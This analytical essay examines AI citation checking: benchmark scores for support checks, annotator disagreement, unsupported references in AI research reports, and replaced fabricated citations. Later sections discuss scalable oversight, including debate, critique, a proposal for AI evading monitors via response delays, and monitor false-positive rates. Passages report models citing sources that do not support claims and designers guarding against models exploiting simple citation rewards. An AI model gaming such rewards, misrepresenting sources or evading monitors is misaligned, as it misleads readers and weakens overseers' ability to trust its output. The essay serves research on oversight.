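On SciFact's abstracts, large models from 2025 scored up to 85 out of 100 without special training, and a small model trained for the task scored 87. On the abstracts for the real citations, the same large models scored between 33 and 37. The best trained language model reached 51 with extra sentences from the full text, and SciBERT, an older and much smaller model, reached 53. For citations with errors, no language model had an F1 above 25. A model that caught a quarter of the errors, and was right about a quarter of the citations it flagged, would have an F1 of 25.

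Part of the drop comes from the labels. Huang and colleagues used "contradicted" both for citations that the source only partly supported and for those it didn't support. A model that labelled a mild overstatement "not enough information" therefore got no credit, even though it had detected a problem.

Sarol and colleagues' results have similar problems. They tested GPT-4 in early 2024, and its F1 for inaccurate citations was just 9 out of 100. But 46% of the inaccurate citations were ambiguous, meaning the annotators couldn't tell what the paper was cited for, and comparing the sentence with the source won't reveal that. GPT-4 also saw only five sentences from each paper, and a selection of five contained less than a third of the relevant ones.

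| Test | Material | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 6,350 errors written by a language model | 100% diagnosed in at least one of three attempts |
| Huang and colleagues, SciFact | 1,182 simplified claims | Average F1 of 87 |
| Huang and colleagues, real citations | 222 citations from science journals | Average F1 of 53 |
| Sarol and colleagues | 3,063 citations of biomedical papers | 65% of verdicts correct |

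The 65% in the last row is hardly better than no check. Under the team's simplified labels, 63.5% of the citations were accurate, so a program that accepted everything would have scored about the same if the test set had a similar mix. None of these four tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better on real citations. Still, expecting a large gap between scores on invented and real errors is much safer than assuming that a score near 100% will carry over to a journal's submissions.

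### The limit set by human disagreement

Tests score a checker against human labels, so the labels have to be reliable. After practice, Sarol and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of only 0.31 for how accurate a citation was. To see what this means, suppose that they used each of the eight labels about as often as it appears in the final data. They would then have agreed 40% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.31 means that they covered 31% of the remaining distance to full agreement:

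0.40 + 0.31 × 0.60 = 0.59.

Two annotators would therefore have agreed on about 59% of citations.

If each annotator independently picked the right label with probability *a*, both would be right *a*² of the time. They can't both be right more often than they agree, so *a*² is at most 0.59, their agreement rate, and *a* is at most 0.77. A perfect checker would score no more than 77% against one annotator's labels. Sarol and colleagues improved the final labels by having a second person review every citation and one annotator make a last pass over all of them. This surely made the labels more consistent, but one person can also make the same mistake repeatedly.

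Even when raters agree more often, their mistakes limit a checker's measured detection rate more than one might expect. At the average kappa of 0.73 in medical studies, with 16.9% of quotations marked as errors, two raters would agree about 92% of the time. If they misjudge good and bad quotations equally often, each is right about 96% of the time. Out of 1,000 quotations, a rater would label 169 as errors, but about 34 of those would actually be good. A perfect checker would flag only the other 135 of the 169, for a measured detection rate of 80%. A checker that scored 95% on those labels would have to share some of the rater's mistakes.

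The same arithmetic applies to SourceCheckup, a system by Wu and colleagues that splits chatbots' medical answers into individual statements and has a language model compare each with its source. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of physicians more often than physicians agreed with one another, but this doesn't mean that GPT-4 was a better judge than a physician.

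Suppose each of three physicians is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two of them would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and the majority of the three would be right 97% of the time. A model that is also right 90% of the time would agree with the majority 88% of the time, because the majority makes fewer mistakes than any one physician. The result is therefore consistent with the model being no better than a single physician, or even slightly worse. That may still be good enough for a first pass over thousands of statements.

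People agree with each other much more when someone has already found the evidence for them. Li and colleagues gave three experts the relevant excerpt beside each citing sentence and asked what type of error the sentence contained. The experts' average kappa was 0.73. Sarol and colleagues' annotators had to search the full paper themselves, and their kappa for which sentences were relevant was 0.37. Li and colleagues also used specialists and artificial errors, but having to find the evidence probably causes much of the disagreement.

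### Which errors models catch

Current models are good at catching simple claims that an abstract plainly contradicts, and fairly good at catching claims when the source lacks the claimed fact. Before training, one small model that Huang and colleagues tried accepted 87% of all claims, apparently whenever the claim and the abstract shared a topic. For example, it accepted a claim that vitamin B12 deficiency lowers homocysteine in the blood, even though the abstract never mentioned the vitamin. After training, the model rejected that claim.

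Even the trained models made mistakes that a careful reader would avoid. One dropped a condition from a claim about growing heart cells, which held only when researchers added four particular substances. Another claim was that 1,000 people in the UK carry a brain disease without symptoms, but the source gave only an infection rate. The annotators used the UK's population to conclude that the claim was wrong, while the model classified the evidence as insufficient. Models also had trouble when the claim and the source used different units.

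Larger and newer models probably handle units and arithmetic better. Overstatement is harder to get rid of, because the source is relevant and supports most of the claim. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested six recent systems on whether earlier papers had already answered a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a supplied paper was a near match for the question.

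When the systems checked these claims themselves, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones, a detection rate of 81%, and 3 of the 12 correct ones, a false-positive rate of 25%. These rates are imprecise because there were only 38 claims. The systems could evidently detect most of their own overstatements once they checked for them.

### Unsupported references in AI research reports

An AI system with web search can write a research report whose sources all exist but don't all support its claims. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 references from OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool, and couldn't confirm that any were fabricated. They did not test whether the references supported the tool's answers.

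Tests of support give much worse results. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes Wu and colleagues' 2025 findings with SourceCheckup. Across seven models, 50% to 90% of answers had at least one claim that the cited sources didn't fully support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

Onweller and colleagues found that 94% of GPT-5.4's references led to a page on the right topic, but only 48% supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support rate among the later systems they tested, at 77%. Support fell when the systems searched more. With a limit of two searches or other tool calls, the sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, they supported 17% and 58%, although nearly all the pages were still relevant.

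Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. The scoring method may also contribute. If a reference comes at the end of a passage, the test applies it to every earlier sentence in that passage that has no reference of its own. For example, if four sentences share one reference that supports only the last, the test counts three failures, even if the model never meant to cite that source for the other three. If reports based on more searches have longer passages between references, their scores would fall for this reason alone.

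Other tests give higher scores. Rao and colleagues cite a benchmark of 100 research tasks on which the sources supported 78% of the claims by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude with web search. On another set of 100 tasks, taken from actual use of the search engine Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Differences this large probably depend as much on how each test matches references to sentences as on the systems. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of such reports, has its annotators look for references in earlier sentences and at the end of the report as well as in the sentence they are judging.

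One reason for unsupported references may be that models sometimes add a reference for reasons other than having used the source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a model that retrieves documents before answering. They found that the model's decision to attach a reference was separable from whether the statement had come from the cited passage.

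The errors often make the research look stronger than it is. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (2026), GPT and Gemini drafted updates to a cancer guideline, and both described modest treatment effects as "practice-changing". Reviewers found 62 errors in GPT's drafts and 36 in Gemini's, and in 15 cases GPT had taken the wrong data from a study.

### What a support check costs

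The computing cost is small enough that few journals would find it prohibitive. A medical paper with 40 references would quote them about 62 times, at Baethge and Jergas's average of 1.56 quotations per reference. If each cited paper is about 13,000 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text that AI companies charge for) and the price is $2 per million tokens, reading the cited paper once for every quotation costs about $1.60. BibAgent used 45% to 79% fewer tokens than full reading, which would cut the cost to between 30 and 90 cents. The model's own reasoning would add to this. The total is still well above the four cents that Russinovich and colleagues paid to check that a paper's references exist.

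People's time costs more. At Baethge and Jergas's error rate, 10 or 11 of the 62 quotations would be wrong. A checker that caught 81% of errors and wrongly flagged 25% of good quotations, as the systems that checked their own overstatements did, would flag eight or nine of the wrong quotations and about 13 good ones. Roughly 40% of its flags would be correct. That is a far higher share than for most existence checkers, but only because support errors are much more common than fabricated references.

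At three minutes each, reviewing the flags would take a person about 65 minutes, compared with more than three hours for all 62 quotations. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* (2026) reports similar times for a related task, in which people needed 10 minutes to an hour per review to evaluate and fact-check a model's answers.

All of this assumes that the software can read every source. If it could obtain only 35% of them, as Mocan and colleagues found in biomedicine, it would catch about three of the 10 or 11 errors. A better model wouldn't help much, since even a perfect one would catch only about four. Journals could help more by asking authors to upload the papers their main claims depend on.

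## Where errors remain once existence is checked

At the 0.27% fabrication rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central in August 2025, a biomedical paper with 40 references has on average about 0.1 fabricated ones. At the 8.0% rate of major quotation errors that Baethge and Jergas found, the same paper would also have about three references to real works that don't support its claims at all. A perfect existence check would therefore miss about 97% of these serious errors.

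The comparison is rough, partly because the studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled mostly predate chatbots. They also give rates per quotation, not per reference, but the ratio stays at about 30 to 1 if authors quote fabricated works as often as real ones. The spread between studies matters more. The 95% prediction interval for major errors runs from 2% to 26%, or from 0.8 to about 10 errors in 40 references. A perfect existence check would remove 12% of the serious errors at the low end and 1% at the high end.

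Existence checks would remove a larger share of serious errors where fabrication is more common. On SSRN, the social science archive, 1.91% of references were fabricated. If authors there completely mischaracterize sources as often as psychologists do (in 9.5% of claims), a perfect existence check would remove about one serious error in six.

Quotation errors may also have become more common since 2022. Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, ran 3,078 articles through an AI detector, which flagged 178 (*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, 2026). In more than two-thirds of the flagged articles, staff found plausible sentences citing real, relevant-looking sources that did not contain the information. An existence check would have passed all of those sources. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification. These were encyclopedia articles by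 newcomers, so the rates don't carry over to journals.

The check reduces the total number of serious errors only if it leads to fewer new errors, of the kind it can't detect, than it removes. A small rise in those would cancel the benefit. If one paper in nine gained a single unsupported claim, biomedicine would have as many serious errors as before the check.

### A real source in place of a fabricated one

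In May 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., issued the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic disease in children. The news outlet NOTUS counted seven nonexistent studies among its citations, and officials changed at least 18 references within days. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, counted four nonexistent studies and three real ones that the report had mischaracterized. Together, the two accounts describe five of the changes in enough detail to judge.

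| Claim | Original reference | Replacement | Support for the revised claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of anxiety and depression in adolescents | No such article | A 2024 survey report | Yes, with figures of 21% and 17% |
| Advertising and teenagers' use of antidepressants | No such article | A 2006 study with data from 1994 to 2001 | Yes, after officials softened the claim |
| Overprescription of asthma drugs | No such article | A study of one Medicaid program in Texas | Partial |
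| Psychotherapy works better than medication for children | A real study, misread | An overview of research on adults | No |
| Decline of school recess since the 1970s | A real study with the wrong authors | A different study by the authors wrongly named | No |

The asthma reference is the only clear case of a fabricated reference becoming a quotation error. The original claim was that doctors overprescribe drugs in 25% to 40% of mild cases. The new version dropped the figures and cited a real paper by Harold Farber, the doctor whose name had been on the fabricated one. Farber told NOTUS that his results came from one program and did not describe the whole country. The two replacements that failed outright took the place of real sources, and an existence check would have passed both.

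The BMJ reported that the new links mostly led to real articles that did not necessarily support the claims, while Tuquero concluded that the replacements for the fabricated references backed the report's findings. The table provides some support for both conclusions, but it covers fewer than a third of the changes, and reporters probably checked the ones that seemed suspicious most closely.

Deloitte's report on welfare compliance for the Australian government is a clearer case of displacement. Deloitte revised it in October 2025, after the legal scholar Chris Rudge pointed out nonexistent references. *Deloitte AI Scandal* (Karp, 2025) reports that two academics cited in the new version questioned whether their work was relevant. *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report* quotes Rudge's complaint that Deloitte might have replaced one fabricated reference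 with "five, six or seven or eight" others.

The total number of errors depends on how many real references replace each fabricated one. If an author replaces each fabricated reference with *k* real ones, and each fails to support the claim with probability *u*, one error becomes *k* × *u* errors on average. With one replacement each, the total can't rise, and it falls unless every replacement fails. With six, the total rises if more than one in six replacements fails. But six real sources still give the reader better evidence than a work that doesn't exist, even if only one of the six is relevant.

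Displacement is probably most likely when the original reference had no real counterpart. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classified 100 fabricated references from NeurIPS papers. According to Rao and colleagues' summary, 66 were complete inventions and 27 had some corrupted details. An author whose reference is a corrupted version of a real paper can restore that paper, which may well be the one they meant. If the reference is a complete invention, the author has to find a source for a sentence that is already written, or delete the sentence.

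Retraction Watch describes an author who supplied two new reference lists for an article full of fabricated references. The first list also included nonexistent works, while the second contained only real ones. An existence check would pass the second list whether or not its references fitted the text.

These cases prove that displacement happens, but nobody has measured how often. All of them involve embarrassed authors working under public pressure, who may have hurried more than someone correcting a manuscript before submission.

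### References that the software leaves out

Existence checkers usually skip sources that bibliographic databases don't cover. When Zhao and colleagues removed references that did not look academic, the unmatched share fell from 4.9% to 2.33%. The removed references made up about 2.6% of the total, or nearly three million. That share is almost ten times the fabrication rate they estimated for PubMed Central. Most were surely real websites, news stories and government reports, but an invented government report would have been removed too. Xu and colleagues also left non-academic sources out of their count, and the *Lancet* audit excluded nearly a quarter of all references.

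Language models do invent such sources. In tests by Rao and colleagues, 3% to 13% of the web addresses the models gave did not exist. An author who knows that a journal checks only articles could replace a chatbot's invented articles and keep its invented reports and web pages. Whether authors do this is untested. A test would compare the mix of sources and the rate of dead links before and after a journal starts screening. Journals could catch some invented sources by testing every web address, although a dead link often belongs to a real page that has moved.

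### Fabricated works that databases list

Google Scholar lists some works, such as the untraceable paper on hardware Trojans, only because other papers cite them. Information Matters points out that a researcher who finds such an entry may take it as proof that the work exists.

Researchers cited nonexistent papers before chatbots existed. A publisher's sample reference, "The art of writing a scientific article", had 398 citing records in the Web of Science database by October 2017, according to *The mystery of the phantom reference*. A follow-up, *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), attributes these citations to sloppy writing, poor quality control and possibly a software bug. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* discusses another nonexistent paper, which had 43 citations in Google Scholar.

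Zhao and colleagues counted references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. The rate of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied.

This may already lead checkers to accept fabricated works, but nobody has measured how often. In their audit, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed the same title cited consistently across several papers. This sensible rule protects old, obscure and foreign works that no database holds, but it can also let through a fabricated reference that enough authors have repeated.

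Chatbots sometimes fabricate the same reference twice, so two researchers who ask the same question may cite the same nonexistent paper without copying each other. But most fabrications did not recur when Xu and colleagues repeated their requests, so most will probably never collect several citations.

Wrong details spread more easily through databases because many authors copy references straight from them. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 72.6% of respondents said they mostly get their references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button. One incorrect title, which appeared in 16 of the papers Xu and colleagues examined, had 220 citations in Google Scholar, so a checker that searched for it there would find an apparent match.

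Checkers could protect themselves by accepting only a publisher's record, a registered DOI or the text itself as evidence that a work exists. They would then flag more works that are real but have none of these, and people would have to look them up. A compromise would be to report entries that rest only on citations as "unconfirmed" instead of "found".

### Readers who take "verified" to mean "supported"

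A journal that screens references may want to tell its readers and reviewers, but some who see a note that software has verified the references may conclude that the sources back the claims, and look less closely. Authors might make the same mistake about papers a chatbot suggests. Some already cite these without reading them, and a mark confirming that a paper exists could make reading it seem even less necessary.

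This effect is untested, but a simple experiment could test it. Reviewers would all receive the same manuscript with several planted quotation errors, and half would also see a note that every reference had passed an automated check. The note would be harmful if the reviewers who saw it reported fewer of the errors.

The harm among reviewers is probably small, because most of them hardly check references now and have little vigilance to lose. Authors are a greater concern, since they are the only people who can be expected to have read every source. Precise wording would be easy to adopt, and "Software found a matching record for each reference" is harder to misread than "references verified".

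### Models trained to pass a citation check

Developers can train a language model by scoring many of its answers and adjusting it to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the score includes a test of whether the cited works exist, the model should learn to cite real works. But any real work would pass this test, whether or not it supports the sentence that cites it.

DeepMind avoided this problem with GopherCite, a 2022 model that backed its answers with quotations from web pages. People rated whether each quotation supported the answer, and training rewarded the answers they rated highly. The software let the model quote only text that was in the source, so it could not earn a reward with an invented quotation. But human ratings are expensive, and newer training methods often use another model as the judge.

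*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes such a method for models that search before answering. A judge model gives a score from 0 to 1 for whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. The judge also deducts up to one point for irrelevant references, because a model could otherwise score highly by citing everything it had retrieved. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) gives no citation reward to a model that answers without searching. It also rewards the model for reacting when the evidence changes, as a model that relies on its sources should. Both methods reward support as well as citation, and their precautions suggest that the designers expected models to exploit a simpler reward.

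Naboulsi tested a scoring model that learned from surface features, such as the number of references and how plausible their authors and journals looked, but not from whether the works existed. Trained assistants' answers scored higher than those of the original models in 86% of pairs. This difference nearly vanished when both answers had the same number of references, so the higher scores were mostly due to quantity. The result does not show that such a score caused the assistants to fabricate references.

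An existence check used in training can also be wrong. In a hand-checked sample that deliberately included many fabrications, the database lookup in Naboulsi's study passed 20 references as real, but only 12 of them were. Training against a lookup like that would reward some fabricated references.

It is therefore plausible but unproven that training shifts errors from nonexistent sources to unsupported claims. Onweller and colleagues found that nearly all links worked, but many of the linked pages did not support the claim. We would expect this pattern from models trained mainly to cite real pages, but also if finding a relevant page is easier than summarizing it correctly. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to train copies of one model, rewarding one for citing pages that exist and another for citing pages that support the claim, and compare their quotation errors.

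### The loss of a warning sign

Fabricated references are a sign of careless work, as their high rate in arXiv's rejected manuscripts suggests. In the Deloitte case, the errors also included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, and the firm agreed to a partial refund (Fortune, 2025). If software had replaced the fabricated references before publication, the false quotation could have remained, and readers would have had less reason to look for it.

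A hypothetical example shows how much help an editor might lose in finding careless manuscripts if authors repair fabricated references. Of 1,000 manuscripts, 100 are careless throughout, and fabricated references appear in 30% of these and in 2% of the other 900. An editor who closely examines all 48 manuscripts with fabricated references will find 30 careless ones. If the authors had run a repair tool first, the editor would not have this guide, and 48 manuscripts picked at random would include about five careless ones.

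Repair tools already work fairly well. Rao and Callison-Burch tested one called clibib, which fetches a paper's official record without letting a language model write any of it. The model then revises its reference to match the record. This raised the share of fully correct references from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revisions introduced new errors at a rate of 0.8%, compared with 4.8% when the model searched and revised in a single step.

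All the papers in that test were real, so the results don't show what the tool would do with an invented reference. A tool that replaced an invented reference with the nearest real paper would probably create a quotation error, and it would remove the evidence of the fabrication. A safer tool would correct the details only of works it could identify with confidence and leave the rest for the author to resolve.

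If a tool corrects errors silently, the warning sign is lost to everyone. If it lists its corrections, the author at least sees them and can reread the passages concerned. Journals could ask for the list along with the manuscript, but authors would have good reason to run the tool privately beforehand.

Fabricated references are also becoming a less useful sign of carelessness for another reason. Tay points out that academic search tools that take their references from a fixed collection almost never fabricate one, but can still misrepresent what the cited work says. As more authors use these tools, fewer careless papers will contain a fabricated reference, whatever journals do. Editors will need other ways to choose which papers to examine. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes one such method. The organization still uses an AI detector to decide which text needs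 a closer look, but doesn't treat the result as proof.

A fabricated reference is a warning sign that a manuscript's other claims may lack support. That is a reason to record the reference before removing it and to check the support for a few of those claims, but not a good reason to leave it in the published paper.

### The case for existence checks

Fabricated references cause a separate harm, which an existence check prevents. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* argues that they are more serious than formatting slips because they present a result as established when no such work exists, leave readers with nothing to consult, and credit people with papers they never wrote. This false credit goes disproportionately to prolific researchers. Zhao and colleagues found that the identifiable researchers named in fabricated references had published 68.8% more than the researchers named in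 comparable real references. Librarians and readers also waste time looking for the nonexistent works.

Having to find a real source can improve the claim itself. Officials dropped the MAHA report's figure of 25% to 40% for asthma overprescription once they had to cite an actual study. They also replaced its statement that antidepressant advertising led parents to make inappropriate requests with a milder one about greater use of the drugs. The new asthma sentence still overstates Farber's findings, but this is a smaller overstatement than giving a precise national figure with no study behind it.

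Readers can also expose a misused real source by opening it. Anyone who opens the overview cited for the claim about psychotherapy can see that it covers adults, and its lead author, the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, said so as soon as NOTUS asked him. With a fabricated reference, readers can establish only that they haven't found the work. So when errors shift from fabricated references to misused real sources, simple software can no longer catch them, but any reader who has the paper and is willing to read it can.

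The argument that existence checks free reviewers for harder work is weaker. Few reviewers look references up now, so software would save most of them very little time. The benefit would come only if editors also asked reviewers for something new, such as checking whether two or three important sources support the claims they are cited for.

Deterrence could matter more. Authors who expect every reference to be looked up have a reason to look them up first. Those who do so by hand will at least see each paper's title and abstract, which might prevent some quotation errors too. But software is far quicker, and authors who use it won't see the title or abstract.

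Existence checks probably lower the total number of serious errors slightly. The total would stay the same only if nearly every fabricated reference became a quotation error, or if authors and reviewers became noticeably less careful about everything else. The known replacements don't support the first possibility, since several of them backed the claims they were cited for, and nobody has tested the second.

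### Data that would decide it

The obvious test is to measure quotation errors at one venue before and after it begins screening. Researchers would need about 3,200 quotations from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in major errors from 8% to 10%. Checking them at three minutes each would take 160 hours per period, and more if errors cluster in a few papers. Researchers would also need a similar venue without screening for comparison, because authors' use of AI is changing at the same time.

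That test would miss a smaller rise, such as one from 8.0% to 8.27%, which would cancel the benefit of a perfect existence check in biomedicine. Detecting that rise would take about 160,000 quotations from each period, five times as many as Baethge and Jergas gathered from four decades of studies. Software could read that many, but its error rate would have to stay constant to within a fraction of a percentage point.

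Following individual references would take much less work. A conference or journal that returns manuscripts because of fabricated references could compare each manuscript with the version its authors submit next. For each fabricated reference, a reader would record whether the authors had deleted the claim, softened it or found a new source, and whether any new source supported the claim. Checking 200 replacements for support would take about ten hours, and would be enough to estimate the share that don't support their claims to within about seven percentage points. ACL's organizers could start with the more than 100 papers they rejected in 2026, once the authors resubmit them.

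Zhao and colleagues traced fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints and found that about one in seven had disappeared by the time a journal published the paper. Both versions of those papers are public, so anyone could already look up what the authors put in place of the missing references.

To measure the less direct effects, a journal would have to assign manuscripts at random. It could screen half on arrival and tell those authors the results, and check the other half only after acceptance. If the published papers in the first group had fewer fabricated references but more quotation errors, screening would have replaced one kind of error with another. If they had fewer of both, it would have made authors more careful.

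## What reference checking shows about scalable oversight

A journal that screens references can later check how well the screening worked by having someone look up every reference. Researchers who develop oversight methods look for similar tasks, ones that are too hard for the overseer but that someone else can mark. Bowman and colleagues used such tasks in 2022, in a design called sandwiching because the AI system knows more about a subject than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts answer questions with the system's help, and the researchers measure how close their answers come to the experts' answers.

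### Sandwiching, critique and debate

Bowman and colleagues gave people exam questions on specialized subjects, and questions about long passages that they had only minutes to read. Participants could question a chatbot that was often wrong. They scored higher than either the chatbot alone or people without help, but lower than experts. The same design, called sandwiching, would suit checks of whether a cited paper supports a claim. A reviewer from a neighboring field would be the non-expert, the software would be the fallible helper, and a specialist who knows the cited paper could mark the result.

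A model can also help an overseer by pointing out flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to criticize summaries. People who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model to criticize code, some of it containing bugs that contractors had inserted. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer false ones than it did.

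A reference checker's flag corresponds to a short critique in the code experiment, and a false flag corresponds to an imaginary bug. ICLR had people recheck every flag, an arrangement close to the experiment's human-and-model teams. The main difference is that errors are much rarer in references. Code with a planted bug always contains an error, but well under 1% of references are fabricated, so people who recheck flags spend most of their time clearing good references.

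In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. In their first experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. When two debaters chose which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59% to 89%.

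Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) came much closer to a support check in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while two models that could read it argued for different answers and quoted from it. Software marked which quotations were in the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

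The same method could work for references. For the claim that Nigerian doctors are the largest group, one model would quote the sentence about the largest increase, and the other would point out that an increase is not a total. A reviewer could judge that exchange without reading the paper. But *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate reliably beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, such as mathematics, the results were mixed. Debate may therefore help overseers more with finding evidence than with weighing it.

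### From looking up to judging

Three checks are progressively harder to grade: whether a work exists, whether it supports a claim, and whether all the evidence together warrants a paper's conclusion. One sign of this difficulty is how often competent people agree. Where possible, the table reports kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. The tasks have different numbers of possible answers, so only large differences in the values mean much.

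| Question | What settles it | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited work exist? | A search of existing records | Naddaf and Quill settled 87 of 100 suspicious papers |
| Does it support the claim? | Reading the source | 0.73 on average in medicine, 0.31 for Sarol and colleagues |
| Is the paper sound overall? | Expert judgement | 0.17 |
| Which research proposal is better? | Expert judgement, and sometimes later results | 0.06 at first, 0.54 for selected pairs |

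The 0.17 comes from *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010), which pooled 48 studies of agreement between journal reviewers on the same manuscript. It covers overall ratings and recommendations, which also depend on novelty and importance. Still, it means that a benchmark for this kind of judgement has unreliable labels. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge 1,099 machine learning proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions. Its labels are reviewers' soundness scores, so a model that matched them perfectly would also match the reviewers' mistakes.

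The last row comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of AI safety research. A language model wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. One proposal was to test whether an AI system could evade a monitoring program by using what it observes while being monitored, such as response delays. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal was scored by four of them, first alone and again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

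Before the discussions, one researcher's choice between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% for choices a researcher made with strong confidence. It rose to 83% when Baig and colleagues also required the researcher's two scores to differ by at least two points. But only 19 of the 353 post-discussion comparisons met both conditions, so the high agreement came mainly from excluding most of the comparisons.

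To get more pairs, the team also compared proposals for different questions. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, and the team estimates that another researcher would make the same choice on 77% of them. Guessing would give 50%, so 77% is 54% of the way from chance to perfect agreement (0.27/0.50). The original 53% was 6% of the way.

The 19 models in the test scored between about 41% and 60%. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20, so even the best model, Claude Fable 5, was only just distinguishable from guessing. The true uncertainty is larger because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

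Strong general ability evidently doesn't make a model agree with these researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, yet both scored near chance on TASTE.

Part of the gap comes from a correctable bias in how models judge proposals that answer the same question. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18 pairs, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, although their instructions warned against this. Hiding the question improved their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

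The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the raters nor the models, which had no web search, had enough resources to give a considered opinion.

More time would have settled only some of the disagreements. Baig and colleagues classified the reasons for disagreement in the recorded discussions. Misreading, confusing text, unclear questions and ignorance of earlier work accounted for 37%, and more time to read and search would help with most of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about how experiments would turn out or how future AI systems would behave. A further 21% came from different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count, which more reading would not resolve.

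Some tests of research judgement use experimental results as the answer key. Others that Baig and colleagues cite use citation counts or acceptance for publication. TASTE uses the preferences of ten people, so a low score may partly reflect disagreement with them rather than poor judgement. The low scores don't prove that models can't judge research, but they are a good reason to check models' judgements before using them where no result will arrive in time to correct them.

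### Whether failure on references predicts failure elsewhere

Reviewers let fabricated references through even though anyone can check whether a work exists and science has better records than almost any other field. One interpretation is that people have little hope of supervising AI work that is harder to check. Another is that the reviewers failed because they had no time and no reason to check, and that software can check for them.

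Both arguments are easier to assess if we separate looking from recognizing. The chance of catching an error is

*P*(caught) = *P*(someone checks it) × *P*(they recognize it when they check).

A reviewer who looks up four of a paper's 40 references has a 10% chance of checking a particular fabricated one. Reviewers nearly always recognize a fabricated reference when they look it up, so the chance of catching it is also about 10%. Most reviewers at least look at the methods, since they have to read that section anyway, yet those in Schroter's experiment caught only about three in ten major errors of method. Reviewers therefore miss fabricated references because they don't look them up, but they miss major errors of method mostly because they don't recognize them.

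The pessimist can't simply infer failure at a hard task from failure at an easy one, because the easy task failed at a step that software can do almost perfectly. A program that looks up every reference raises the first factor to 1. The optimist's reply is also weak, because success at looking up references is no evidence that software can recognize a biased experiment or a weak research proposal. Support checks are more informative because they need both factors, and models did much worse on real citations than on simplified claims.

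A better argument for pessimism is that institutions can be slow to use the checks they have. Databases and title searches existed long before ChatGPT, and checking a list was easy, but ICLR didn't screen its submissions until late 2025, and NeurIPS left the problem to reviewers that year. Most researchers in the survey by Xu and colleagues held authors responsible for references, so nobody else had a strong reason to act. A company that runs thousands of AI agents under deadline could easily have the same problem, with a simple check available and nobody assigned to run it.

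Once conferences acted, they found and removed many fabrications, which supports the optimist. But software could do only part of the checking. At ICLR it produced about 9,000 flags, which people then had to judge. An AI company that monitors its agents would have the same problem. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless actions, it would flag about ten harmless actions for every harmful one, even if it caught every harmful one.

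Developers of automated research are choosing tasks partly by how easy they are to check. Anthropic built AI agents that try to correct one fault at a time in a small model, such as a tendency to deceive. It considers this work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. It notes, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that flawed human judgement can let an automated researcher's errors go undetected on tasks that are harder to supervise.

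That is a sensible place to start, but a good benchmark score doesn't show whether a fix works outside the benchmark or leaves the model's other abilities intact. People still have to check this, and Anthropic counts such checking among the tasks that take up researchers' time. If agents produce fixes faster than people can check them, fixes with good scores but unknown value will accumulate. Similarly, a matching title shows only that a cited paper exists, and a perfect existence check would leave nearly all the serious errors in biomedical references.

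### Careless authors and strategic ones

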